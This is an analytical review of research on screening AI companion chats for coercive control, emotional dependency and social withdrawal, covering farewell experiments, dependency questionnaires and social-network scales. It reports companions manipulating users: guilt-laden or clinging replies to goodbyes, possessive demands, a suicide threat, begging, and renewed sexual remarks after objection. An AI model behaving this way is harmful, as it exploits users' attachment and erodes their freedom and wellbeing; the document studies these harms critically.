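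De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4, then sent a farewell. The companion answered with a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 adults read a two-line exchange from a fictional app and rated on a 100-point scale how inclined they would be to stop using it. This experiment used the same manipulative messages and a more neutral control.

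| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further seconds in chat | Inclination to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

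All five messages kept people longer than the plain goodbye did. The paper's claim of "up to 14×" more engagement refers to the number of messages people sent, and it sounds large because the baseline is so low. People who got a plain goodbye sent an average of 0.23 more messages, so at least three-quarters of them must have sent none. The largest increase in time was 82 seconds.

The most effective message, which hinted at something more to say, was also the least coercive. It contained no threat or rule and worked through curiosity. The message that described seizing the user's arm held people for 47 extra seconds, and a third of those whose replies were coded reacted negatively, for example by asking "Are you threatening me?" Anger explained some of the extra messages across all five conditions, but guilt and enjoyment explained none. Many people were being polite. In the 250 coded conversations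 where the participant wrote something more, 75% of participants restated that they were leaving.

These results show that a chatbot can briefly delay people who have no bond with it, which doesn't look like obedience under threat. In a follow-up experiment, the curiosity hook worked as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15, but neither is long enough to form an attachment. Begging might work much better on someone who has talked to a companion every night for months, or she might have learned to ignore it.

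Many conversations contain no farewell for a classifier to examine. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for phrases such as "goodbye" and "gtg" and found them in 23%, 12% and 12% of conversations. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and appeared in more than half of some of the longest. Scoring conversations without a goodbye as free of pressure to stay will therefore make short chats look safer than they are.

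### Does control require intent?

Dutton and colleagues asked whether behaviour can be coercively controlling without intent, but did not settle the question. The answer largely determines whether the concept applies to a chatbot.

One tradition defines coercive control by the controller's purpose. Ellen Pence, a founder of the Duluth programme for men who batter, described battering as a system of behaviours to control the victim "for the purposes of the abuser". Stark's word "strategy" also implies a purpose. On this view, an AI companion can't exercise coercive control, because it has no purpose that a user's obedience would serve. If someone instructed it to keep users talking, its replies would serve that person's purpose rather than its own.

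Defining coercive control by intent helps distinguish it from concern. A husband who asks where his wife is may be worried about the icy roads or may be checking that she went straight home, and only the second is control. But researchers don't measure intent directly. Dutton and colleagues point out that the sociologist Michael Johnson classified violent couples by a "motive to control", but the only empirical test of the idea measured controlling tactics. Dutton and colleagues' own scale measures tactics too.

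It is reasonable to infer a person's motive from their tactics. A man who repeatedly makes demands, checks whether they are met and punishes refusal almost certainly wants to be obeyed. The same sequence from an AI companion could come from its character description, from tuning that rewards long chats, or from the many possessive lovers in the fiction it was trained on. A builder can still label the behaviour, but the label is weak evidence of motive.

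The other approach defines control by its effect on the victim. If demands reduce someone's freedom, that is control, whatever produced them. Dutton and colleagues lean this way when they allow that women may comply because of past violence, even if their partner has no specific intent to control them at the time. They also found that people with higher coercion scores had more fear and more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after accounting for physical, sexual and psychological violence. This suggests that living under threats causes harm beyond that caused by the violence, though all the threats in that study came from people.

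By this standard, most of the effects in Chen and Hiniker's interviews are small. The woman who renamed her boyfriend to appease her companion still went to see her boyfriend. Another participant swore to her companion each morning that she loved it, and it kept asking whether she meant it. The suicide threat had a larger effect, frightening a woman away from AI relationships altogether. But the researchers report nobody who gave up a friend, a job or a trip because a companion demanded it. These accounts therefore don't yet document a lasting loss of freedom, which is the most important part of the definition.

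A definition based on effect can also be too broad. If control means getting people to stay longer than they planned, the curiosity hook is the most controlling of De Freitas and colleagues' five messages, and any television series that ends its episodes on a cliffhanger is controlling too. The concept is useful only if the effect involves fear, or giving something up to avoid a bad consequence.

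Intent and effect are also not fully separate, because users' beliefs about a companion's motives can change how they respond, even if the companion has none. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk by De Freitas, perceived manipulative intent suppresses the engagement that comes from curiosity.

In English law, section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it an offence to repeatedly or continuously control or coerce someone with whom the offender is personally connected. The behaviour must have a serious effect on the victim, and the offender must know, or ought to know, that it will. The effect is serious if the victim fears violence on at least two occasions, or suffers serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their day-to-day activities. An offender ought to know what a reasonable person with the same information would know. The prosecution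 doesn't have to prove that the offender wanted power over the victim.

A court could not convict a chatbot under section 76, because it isn't a legal person, or the company that runs it, because the company has no intimate or family relationship with its customers. The elements of the offence are still useful for screening. A transcript can show repeated controlling messages and sometimes the user's distress, but showing that the distress has disrupted the user's daily life usually requires asking them. Whether the operator knew about the effect on the user depends on what its staff have read, measured or heard from users, and a high classifier score can't establish that.

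The effect definition suits a screen better because a screen is meant to find people who may need help. But the label should match the evidence. A reader can identify "controlling messages from the companion" in a transcript, and fear or appeasement in the user turns should have a separate code. A classifier should not label the combination "coercive control", because neither code shows a loss of freedom.

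### The operator's stake

Someone who favours the intent definition might reply that the company has the required purpose. The model doesn't care whether a user stays, but the operator earns money from subscriptions, add-ons and advertising. Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to hold onto their users". They and their co-authors call the methods "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface features that serve the product's interests by exploiting people's urge to build and look after relationships.

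The best example is the AI boyfriend that blocked its user. She had a daily allowance of free messages, and arguments used it up quickly, so she often had to pay to make up with the AI. This comes close to Dutton and colleagues' definition of coercion. The demand is payment, the consequence of refusing is an unresolved quarrel, and the operator can enforce that consequence and see whether she paid.

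An ordinary subscription fits that description too, since a customer who doesn't pay loses access. Dutton and colleagues faced a similar problem with couples, and asked their advisers how to separate everyday coercion from the kind found in abusive relationships. The boyfriend's case would differ from an ordinary subscription because the product started the quarrel and then charged for ending it. One user's account can't show that anyone planned this, because a character that argues a lot would use up a message limit even if nobody had intended it to.

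The farewell audit gives the argument some support, because Flourish had no paid add-ons and produced no manipulative replies. But Flourish is only one app, and its purpose differed from that of the others. Among the other five, the rates of manipulative replies don't follow the business model closely. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising and sold add-ons, yet Chai's rate was less than a quarter of the rate for either of the other two. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the messages come from optimisation, developers' prompts or side effects of training, and whether designers know how common they are.

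Much of the evidence for a profit motive is also inference. Hiniker and colleagues give a monetisation strategy for each pattern, but several of these are things platforms *could* do, such as selling access to a companion's deepest secrets. Researchers can learn what a product does from users and their chat logs, but to show why it does so, they would need the company's prompts, its training targets or its records of which replies it tested and kept.

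Even a proven profit motive would explain only part of the behaviour. The operator profits when the user stays and pays, not when she changes her dress, and it may lose her if the companion insists. In the last experiment, people rated their inclination to quit at 74 out of 100 after reading the arm-grabbing message, against 46 for the neutral message and about the same, 43, for the curiosity hook. These results suggest that an operator concerned only with revenue would prefer subtle manipulation, such as the hook, to open control, although attached users may be more forgiving than people reading about a fictional app.

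The operator's stake is mainly in keeping the user. That makes the case for applying coercive control fairly convincing for barriers to leaving, plausible for isolation, and weak for rules about clothes or accusations of infidelity. If a company has tuned its product to resist goodbyes, the problem is in the product, and the company should change it rather than flag the users who find it hard to leave.

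### Requested characters, abused companions and platform changes

Some users want a possessive companion. If someone writes a jealous vampire into a story and enjoys the jealousy, they are the author of its demands, and neither definition of control fits unless the story starts to affect their life. The codebook needs to specify whether to exclude role-play altogether, but choosing a character is poor evidence that the user wanted everything it does. For example, the companion that threatened suicide was a user-generated character based on a mentally ill character from a book. The woman who dated it didn't know the book, and at first it had seemed like a gentleman.

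The companion's response to an objection is a better sign. The same woman told her companion to stop making sexual remarks, and it apologised but then started again. This pattern is visible in a transcript and counts against the user directing the scene.

User-made characters also complicate the farewell audit. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random. Some of the clinging may have come from the people who wrote those characters, so the 59% for PolyBuzz doesn't necessarily describe how the company's underlying model behaves. The source of the clinging makes no difference to the user, but it determines whether the operator needs to change the model or the rules for publishing characters.

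The user can also threaten the companion. "Tell me you love me or I'll delete you" is a demand backed by a credible threat, because the user can carry it out. This is a clearer case of coercion under Dutton and colleagues' formal definition than anything a companion is likely to write. It would not count as coercion under a definition based on effects, because the companion has no friends, work or money to lose, though this leaves open whether a language model can be harmed in some other way.

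Most of the scale's questions cover both what the partner did to the respondent and what the respondent did to the partner. In Dutton and colleagues' sample of 757 adults, 245 said they had been both victim and perpetrator of partner violence. A builder who borrows the scale therefore has to record who wrote each message, or a user's threats could raise the companion's score for control. A user's cruelty to a companion isn't evidence of over-attachment, but a user who exercises power over a companion may still care about it. One person told Hiniker and colleagues that she sometimes hits "regenerate" when her companion begs her not to abandon it, and then feels bad for having erased what it said.

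Platform changes involve the most power, since an operator can rewrite a companion's personality overnight, but the least coercion. According to Iyer, some users found their companions cold and dismissive after Replika removed erotic role-play, and reported heartbreak, depression or trauma. If coercive control were defined only by the distress it causes, this change would be among the most serious things any companion company has done to its users.

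But the company wasn't demanding anything from those users, and nobody could have avoided the change by obeying. Iyer attributes it to legislation in Italy. The change was more like a landlord closing a building than a husband threatening his wife. The tenants may suffer badly, and they have good reason to want notice and a say, but calling it coercive control would hide what went wrong. A classifier should also consider when a message was written, because many users may write about loss and panic in the weeks after such a change. Their messages would be evidence about the update as well as about their attachment.

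## Choosing and rewording a questionnaire for emotional dependency

Questionnaires about emotional dependency may be more useful than those about control in a screen for over-attachment, because an AI companion has little influence over a user who could happily do without it. They are also easier to adapt. Their questions are about the respondent's own feelings, so a researcher can replace "my partner" with "the AI" and give them to chatbot users. Some teams have done this, and others have written new scales for chatbot users. These scales give very consistent scores, but there is little evidence so far that a high score means someone is dependent.

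### Questionnaires about people

Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues published the Affective Dependence Scale in 2022, and researchers have since used it in several chatbot studies, including a randomised trial in 2025. People rate its 24 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One of its dimensions is craving. Some researchers call it the Emotional Dependence Scale, which makes it look like a separate instrument. According to *Emotional Dependence and Narcissism in Couple Relationships*, the validation sample was 880 people from the Spanish population, and a threshold of 2.45, presumably an average across the 24 statements, identifies emotional dependence.

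Other questionnaires divide dependency into parts. *The Impact of Insecure Attachment on Emotional Dependence on a Partner* describes the Emotional Dependence Questionnaire, whose items range from worrying about abandonment to threatening self-harm to stop a partner from leaving. *Exercise Addiction and Intimate Partner Violence* uses the shorter Emotional Dependence in Dating scale, which researchers validated on Spanish university students.

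| Questionnaire | Items | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Affective Dependence Scale | 24 | Dependence on a partner, including craving |
| Emotional Dependence Questionnaire | 23 | Separation anxiety, need for affection, changing plans, fear of loneliness, impulsive acts to prevent a break-up, attention seeking |
| Emotional Dependence in Dating | 12 | Avoiding being alone, need for exclusivity, need to please, unequal relationship |
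| Interpersonal Dependency Inventory | 48 | Emotional reliance on another person, lack of social self-confidence, assertion of autonomy |
| Experiences in Close Relationships, short form | 16 | Attachment anxiety, attachment avoidance |

Hirschfeld and colleagues developed the Interpersonal Dependency Inventory in the 1970s with students and psychiatric patients. It measures dependency as a personality trait, so someone can score high on it without having a partner.

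Attachment anxiety is a separate trait. It is worry about whether the people one is close to will stay and return one's love, and a typical item asks about needing a lot of reassurance. An anxious person may worry about all their close relationships without depending on anyone in particular. The Affective Dependence Scale has a threshold, but the other two scales don't. Higher scores only mean more dependency on the dating scale and more insecurity on the attachment scale.

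### Swapping the partner for an AI

Two studies from October 2026 show how researchers reword a scale. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,589 Chinese pupils with an average age of 14.6. *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,622 pupils of the same average age. Both teams used paper questionnaires in classrooms in November 2025, and both ended up with a five-item scale.

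The first step is to choose items. Yang and colleagues took theirs from the craving dimension of the Affective Dependence Scale. Zhao and colleagues combined items from that scale with items from a questionnaire about rapport with robots.

Next, the researchers replace the partner in the questionnaire with the AI. Some sentences still sound romantic afterwards, and the researchers can drop or rewrite them. Yang and colleagues rewrote them to suit how adolescents rely on chatbots.

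Experts then judge whether each item is clear and relevant. Yang and colleagues asked five specialists in psychology, adolescent health and digital behaviour. An item's score is usually the share of experts who approve it. The five items scored between 0.80 and 1.00, with an average of 0.96, which is consistent with 24 approvals out of 25.

The team also tries the items on a few people from the intended group to check that they understand the wording as the researchers do. Yang and colleagues changed some wording after such a pretest. Zhao and colleagues describe neither an expert review nor a pretest of their five items.

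Finally, the researchers give the scale to a large sample and run a factor analysis, which estimates how many underlying quantities could explain the pattern of answers. Zhao and colleagues split their sample into two random halves of 811, using one to find the number of factors and the other to check the result. Both halves supported a single factor, which accounted for 78% of the variation in answers in the first half. Yang and colleagues also found one factor.

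Cronbach's alpha, which summarises how closely people's answers to a scale's items agree, was 0.946 for Yang and colleagues' scale and 0.948 for Zhao and colleagues' scale. Researchers usually call anything above 0.9 excellent. However, the two papers share some authors and the scales' items share a source, so the results don't independently confirm each other.

Neither paper's description of its scale includes the wording of the five items, so readers can't judge how much of the original meaning remains. Craving is also only one part of dependency. Someone could crave a chatbot's company and still look after her own interests. The robot items are a problem too, because feeling rapport with a machine is not a sign of needing it.

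The original threshold also can't be used with the reworded questionnaire. Pupils in Zhao and colleagues' study scored an average of 12.27 out of 25, or 2.45 per item. If the Affective Dependence Scale also scores answers from 1 to 5, that average equals its cut-off, and applying the cut-off would label about half the sample as emotionally dependent on AI. It is much more likely that the five new items are easier to agree with than the 24 old ones.

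### Scales written for AI

Some researchers think rewording an older questionnaire is the wrong way to start. For *LLM-D12*, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) wrote 26 items from their own theory of how people come to rely on language models, tested them on 526 adults in the UK, and kept 12. Six cover instrumental dependency, meaning reliance on the model for decisions and tasks, and six cover relationship dependency.

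The relationship items are about sharing one's private life, treating the model as a genuine companion, feeling less alone, having a livelier social life, using the model as more than a tool, and needing to talk to others less. Only the last is close to exclusivity, and none is about distress at losing the model or neglecting one's own interests. A user who confides in a chatbot every evening but also has plenty of friends could score high. Yankouskaya and colleagues write that relationship dependency "is not about emotional attachment in the traditional sense". The items about feeling unsure or uneasy without the model are the closest to separation distress, but they are in the instrumental half because they concern decisions.

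The researchers also argue that dependency on language models is not just another digital addiction, partly because items resembling addiction symptoms failed their statistical checks. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the items may have failed more because of their phrasing than because of their link to addiction. All seven items that failed the first check were reverse-worded, so that agreeing meant less dependency. One of them was about spending exactly as much time with the model as one needs. Reverse-worded items often perform badly because people misread them, and only one of the original eight made it into the final scale.

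Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale for Chinese college students*, started from addiction research. They asked 64 students to rate how dependent they felt on conversational AI from 1 to 9, and interviewed the 31 who scored above the average of 7.88. They drafted 51 items from the interviews and earlier addiction questionnaires, then used factor analysis to cut them to 20. Five of the draft items were about "virtual intimacy", but none of the final scale's four dimensions is about intimacy.

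The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale is mostly about tasks. Typical items cover opening a chatbot before starting work and struggling to find information without one. Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, translated its eight items into Spanish and gave them to 200 students in Paraguay. The scale has no clinical cut-off.

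| Scale | Items | What it covers | Tested on | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-D12 | 12 | Relationship dependency; instrumental dependency | 526 UK adults | 0.91; 0.84 |
| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | 20 | Uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification, negative impact | Chinese students, in samples of 547 to 1,081 | 0.96 in the largest sample |
| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, Spanish version | 8 | Reliance on chatbots, mainly for tasks | 200 students in Paraguay | 0.83 |

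The Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, published in 2025 by the psychologists Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio, takes its structure from attachment research. It separately measures anxiety about getting enough reassurance from an AI and avoidance of closeness with it. It is the nearest equivalent to the attachment scales for people, but it shares their limitation for screening, because a user can want reassurance without organising her life around getting it.

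When choosing a questionnaire for companion chats, the sample it was tested on matters as much as its items. Few of these studies included many people who use AI for companionship. In Barrios and colleagues' sample, 59.5% mainly used chatbots to answer academic questions, and only 5% (ten people) mainly used them for emotional support. In the LLM-D12 study, the average answer to the item about having less need to talk to others was 2.06, where 2 means "disagree". A scale that works well among people with little dependency can still fail to separate moderate from severe cases.

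### What a high alpha leaves open

Alpha depends only on the number of items and how strongly they correlate. If a scale has *k* items and the average correlation between pairs is *r*, then alpha is roughly *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). A five-item scale needs an average correlation of about 0.78 to reach the alpha of 0.95 in the two adolescent studies, while a 20-item scale reaches 0.90 with an average correlation of only 0.31.

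The formula for alpha doesn't test whether the items measure dependency. Five versions of "I enjoy talking to the AI" would correlate strongly and give a high alpha, as would five questions about how often someone uses it. When a researcher rewords five similar sentences about craving, the answers may agree because the items all measure dependency, because they all measure enthusiasm for AI, or because bored respondents circled the same number for every item. Factor analysis can't distinguish these explanations, since any of them would produce a single factor.

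A very high alpha can be a warning that the items repeat each other. In Yang and colleagues' study, alpha was higher than another estimate of consistency, composite reliability, which was 0.890. Alpha shouldn't exceed composite reliability when the items share only the one thing they measure, so either some items overlap in wording or one of the figures is wrong.

A questionnaire can be internally consistent without measuring emotional dependency. Barrios and colleagues' scale had an alpha of 0.83, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with anxiety and 0.10 with depressive symptoms. The scale may still measure dependency, since a dependent person may feel fine while the chatbot is available. But a student who opens a chatbot before every essay could get the same score without being emotionally dependent on it.

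Comparing the scale with other measures gives better evidence. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.22 between their scale and one for addiction to short videos, so theirs doesn't just measure a general inability to stop using a phone. They didn't measure how much the pupils used AI, and neither did Zhao and colleagues, which makes dependency hard to separate from heavy use. Scores in the two studies correlated with anxiety in the expected direction, but the correlations, 0.17 and 0.15, account for less than 3% of the variation in scores.

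Chen and colleagues compared their scale with more of the relevant measures. Scores correlated at 0.51 with social media addiction, 0.39 with insecure attachment to people and 0.35 with loneliness. That pattern fits a scale for compulsive technology use better than one for an emotional bond. However, the total score obscures a relevant difference between dimensions. The withdrawal dimension correlated at 0.44 with insecure attachment, while the dimension for using AI to improve one's mood correlated at only 0.10.

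The scale's most impressive figure, a correlation of 0.78 between its negative-impact dimension and difficulties in friendships, is its least informative, because the two measures contain similar questions. The negative-impact dimension is partly about AI causing conflict in relationships, and the friendship measure includes an item about having less connection with offline friends.

To show that a reworded scale measures dependency, researchers would need to do several things that none of these studies did:

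- Give the same people a measure of dependency as a trait, such as Hirschfeld's inventory, along with a record of how many hours they use the AI. Scores should follow the trait more closely than the hours.
- Interrupt access for a few days, or wait for an outage, and check whether high scorers are more distressed even after accounting for any work they couldn't do.
- Have clinicians interview a sample of users without knowing their scores. This would also give sensitivity, specificity and a defensible cut-off.
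- Repeat the scale after a few weeks to find out whether it reflects a lasting pattern or a bad day.

Researchers should also compare questionnaire answers with chat logs, though either can be wrong. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9% displayed companionship-style behaviour in their logs but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. Some students may not have recognised this behaviour in themselves, or may have been embarrassed to report it. But a definition of companionship that covers 93% of students probably also includes a good deal of ordinary friendliness.

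### A partner that never gets tired

Even a scale fully validated for human relationships would fit AI companions poorly, because several of its items assume a partner with needs and a life of their own, which a language model doesn't have. The model is also available at any hour and won't lose patience with repeated requests for reassurance, although the company that runs it may impose limits.

| Item or dimension | With a human partner | With an AI companion |
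|---|---|---|
| Changing plans to be with the partner | The partner's time is scarce | The companion will still be there later |
| Fear of abandonment | The partner may lose interest or leave | The operator may alter or close the service |
| Need for exclusivity | The partner has other people to see | The user already has the companion's full attention in the chat |
| Need to please | One person's needs crowd out the other's | The companion has no needs, but may write as if it did |
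| Unequal relationship | The dependent person gives way | The user can restart or delete the companion |

These changes can make the same answer a more or less serious sign of dependency. Cancelling dinner with a friend to talk to a companion may be more serious than cancelling it to see a boyfriend who is home for one night, because the companion will be equally available at midnight. Fear of losing the companion may be less serious than fear of losing a partner, because operators do retire models and the fear can be realistic. Adding up the reworded items as before ignores these changes in how much the answers should count.

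The item on sacrifice is the most likely to drop out of a reworded questionnaire, but it still applies to some apps. The research on companions' goodbyes found that some companions' messages imply they would suffer if the user left. A user who stays up late to comfort a companion is neglecting her own needs for what she experiences as someone else's. A question about this makes sense for apps whose characters plead with users but very little sense for other apps, so scores from different apps aren't directly comparable.

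In *I Can't Do without You*, a review of treatments, the clinical picture of dependency also includes repeatedly choosing partners who are rejecting, elusive or unavailable. AI companions are close to the opposite. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?* points out that they "employ consistent performances that do not tire", and that people who have experienced emotional neglect may find this reliability restorative.

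This may mean that companions attract different people from those whom clinicians treat for dependency, or that the same people use companions and feel better. In the second case, a questionnaire could miss them. An anxious person who gets reassurance whenever she asks may report little anxiety about the relationship, though she would be very distressed if the reassurance stopped. Doubts and arguments regularly expose this need in a relationship with a human partner, but with a companion it may become visible only when the service fails.

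Outages and updates therefore take the place of separation. Chen and colleagues define withdrawal symptoms as the unpleasant feelings people have when network problems, time restrictions or server crashes keep them from the AI. That is a sensible translation, but it needs a follow-up question about what the person missed, because a student whose chatbot crashes the night before a deadline will be upset too. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a scoping review, describes users who feel "incomplete" without access to AI. Some researchers have interpreted this as a deep emotional bond, but people also say they feel incomplete without their phones.

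After an update like Replika's, the companion still answers but may no longer seem the same. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users grieved after a personality update. A question about being unable to reach the AI would miss them, so a questionnaire needs a separate question about changes in its personality. Grief alone is poor evidence of dependency, because people also grieve for friends, pets and houses that they valued without needing them excessively. It is better evidence if the user had already given up other things for the companion, or can't function for weeks afterwards.

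### Attachment, addiction or neither

Researchers disagree about whether these bonds amount to attachment or addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, of 12 studies of people's involvement with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that people can form personally meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They instead describe involvement as a wide spectrum.

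This finding is about the evidence and doesn't show that nobody is attached or addicted. Twelve studies is a small number, and the choice of studies in a narrative review depends heavily on the reviewers' judgement. But other reviews also find the evidence limited. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) assessed 22 empirical studies of reliance on conversational AI and rated 16 as weaker evidence and six as moderate. It also points out that trust, attachment, companionship and dependence are different processes. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) accepts that emotional attachment may contribute to compulsive use in vulnerable people, but does not treat it as an established diagnosis.

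*People are not becoming "AIholic"* goes further and objects to the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". It counts at least four scales for measuring this addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders, and warns that researchers have wrongly treated everyday behaviour as illness before. Calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of harm and impaired control, among other things. A questionnaire built from addiction symptoms can't supply that evidence, because it will find apparent symptoms in any group of enthusiastic users.

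The case in favour depends partly on which kind of human relationship one compares companions with. Attachment theory began with infants, who don't look after their parents, so the lack of reciprocity matters less in that comparison than in one with marriage, where it looks decisive. *Human-AI attachment* sets out the classic requirements: a person turns to the attachment figure for comfort when upset, uses it as a secure base from which to explore, and is distressed by separation. Some researchers argue that an AI can meet these requirements even though the user gives it no support in return, and studies have reported such behaviour among Replika users. On this view, the items on sacrifice don't apply because a companion has no needs, but the rest of the concept still does.

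The secure base is the least convincing part of the case for calling these bonds attachment. A good attachment figure makes it easier to go out and deal with the world. If a companion has become a reason to stay in, the bond may be very strong, but it lacks one of the defining features of attachment. The classic concept may therefore apply least well to the users a screen most needs to find.

Some users also describe themselves as addicted. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries and found three patterns: escapist role-play, companionship, and endless pursuit of information. These accounts are good evidence that some users feel out of control, but they can't show how common this is or whether a clinician would agree. They also suggest that a questionnaire about emotional bonds would miss some compulsive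 users, since a person can spend whole nights asking a chatbot about physics without caring for it at all.

A screen can work without resolving the dispute if it scores the parts of dependency separately. It should also score dependency separately from control and withdrawal. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* combines loss of control, withdrawal-like distress and one-sided intimacy in a single score, and warns against treating that score as a diagnosis or a clinical threshold.

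The Conversational AI Dependence Scale has questions on control and on distress when the AI is unavailable, LLM-D12 has a usable item on no longer needing to talk to others, and the Emotional Dependence Questionnaire has one on abandoning plans. A user who reports problems in all four areas probably needs to talk with someone, whether or not psychologists call the bond attachment. LLM-D12's items on sharing private details and enjoying the company should be left out of the total, because most of the extra users they flagged would be contented.

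## Judging social withdrawal from the chat alone

Control and dependency can both show up in the messages between a person and their companion, but contact with other people happens outside the chat. This makes social withdrawal the hardest of the three problems to judge from a transcript. Good short scales for withdrawal exist, but most of their questions are about things the operator can't see.

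### What the scales count

| Scale | Questions | What it measures | Range | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lubben Social Network Scale, short form | 6 | Number of relatives and friends in contact or available | 0–30 | Below 12 means a limited network |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | 20 | How often the person feels lonely or disconnected | 20–80 | None agreed |
| UCLA scale, short form | 3 | Lacking companionship, feeling left out, feeling isolated | 3–9 | 6 sometimes used, for description only |
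| Hikikomori Questionnaire | 25 | Avoiding people, staying in, lacking emotional support | 0–100 | 42 |

The Lubben scale mostly counts people. It has three questions about relatives and the same three about friends: how many the person is in regular contact with, how many they can talk to about private matters, and how many they could call on for help. Someone who answers "two" every time scores 12, just above the range labeled "limited".

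*Hikikomori* is a Japanese word for shutting oneself away at home for months or years. The questionnaire that Alan Teo and colleagues published in 2018 covers the past six months, so it comes closest to measuring withdrawal as a lasting state. At their cut-off, it had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 61%, but a positive predictive value of only 17%. About five in six positive results were false alarms, even though people had answered direct questions about their own lives.

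People can be isolated, in the sense of having few people in their lives, without feeling lonely. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, measured both isolation and loneliness in 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou. The 168 who used AI for companionship were more isolated than the others, with 33% scoring below 12 on the Lubben scale against 17%. But they were less lonely, averaging 5.0 on the three-question UCLA scale against 5.9.

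Neither score establishes withdrawal, which is a drop in contact. For example, a man who has had two friends since school and still sees both hasn't withdrawn.

The Lubben questions also need a small change because some companion users consider the chatbot a friend. A user with no human friends who counted the companion in all three friendship questions would gain three points. The Guangzhou researchers left AI out of the count, so that it included only respondents' human contacts.

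### What a transcript leaves out

If a user never mentions friends, that doesn't mean they have none. Mentions of friends can also mislead, since a user who often talks about "my friend Anna" may not have seen her for a year.

Detecting a fall in contact also requires a baseline, and the log can't provide one for users who were already isolated when they first opened the app. Even a long log gives a baseline only for how often the user *mentions* people, which can fall because the user has found something else to talk about.

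Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, compared chat transcripts with survey answers about real contacts. They surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom donated 4,664 chat sessions. They measured each person's network with two questions, adapted from the Lubben scale, about relatives and friends they could confide in. People with smaller networks were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. The researchers also used language models to estimate what share of each donor's sessions involved companionship, and found no link between that share and network size. The estimate was zero (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.12), so a weak link remains possible, but there is no sign of one strong enough to use for screening.

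One reason may be that 92.9% of the donors had at least one session that counted as companionship, and a label that fits almost everyone can't pick out the people with few friends. (This is the study that *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* cites, though the participants were adult Character.AI users rather than students.)

Chats carry some information about loneliness. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran classifiers for emotional content over conversations from a month-long trial. People who began the trial lonelier, or with less social contact, tended to trigger the classifiers more often. But this is a difference between group averages, and many sociable people also tell a chatbot about a bad day.

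### The signs that remain

| Sign in the chat | Why it might indicate withdrawal | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled plans | The user gave up contact with a particular person | Illness, tiredness, a quarrel, a dull party |
| Stated preference for the AI | The user may be choosing it over people | Politeness, role-play, one embarrassing topic |
| Longer or more frequent sessions | Time with the companion may replace time with people | Holidays, unemployment, a writing project |
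| Sessions late at night or on weekend evenings | The user may be at home alone | Night shifts, insomnia, a sleeping family |

A cancelled plan is the best of these signs because it involves an actual person and occasion. It is stronger evidence if the user gives the companion as the reason, and stronger still if it happens repeatedly. But a user who has had no invitations for a year has no plans to cancel, so a classifier that relied on this sign would find people who are starting to withdraw and miss those who withdrew long ago.

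Stated preference has a similar limit. Phang and colleagues' code for it covers users who would rather have emotional discussions with the chatbot than with humans, and their example is "It's easier to talk to you than to my friends." Someone who writes that has friends and may still spend time with them.

Session length is easy to collect but is a weak indicator of social withdrawal. In the trial, heavier users tended to lose more social contact over the month, but the correlation between total use and change in contact was only −0.217, so usage accounted for less than 5% of the variation. The length of typed chats is also partly guesswork. Phang and colleagues counted the gap between two messages as use if it was under a minute and otherwise allowed 15 seconds, so ten minutes spent composing a painful message counted as 15 seconds. The trial's researchers didn't collect time of day.

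The obvious remedy is to ask users directly. In a survey, OpenAI asked ChatGPT users whether using it had decreased or increased their desire to interact with other people. Users can compare themselves with how they were before, which someone reading only the chat cannot do, but they may not notice a gradual change.

### The four-week trial

If companion use regularly caused people to see less of each other, heavy use would be a more useful warning sign. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test, run by a team from MIT and OpenAI. The researchers enrolled 2,539 US adults, of whom 981 finished. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person was randomly assigned to one of nine combinations of format (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and topic (personal,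 impersonal or free choice).

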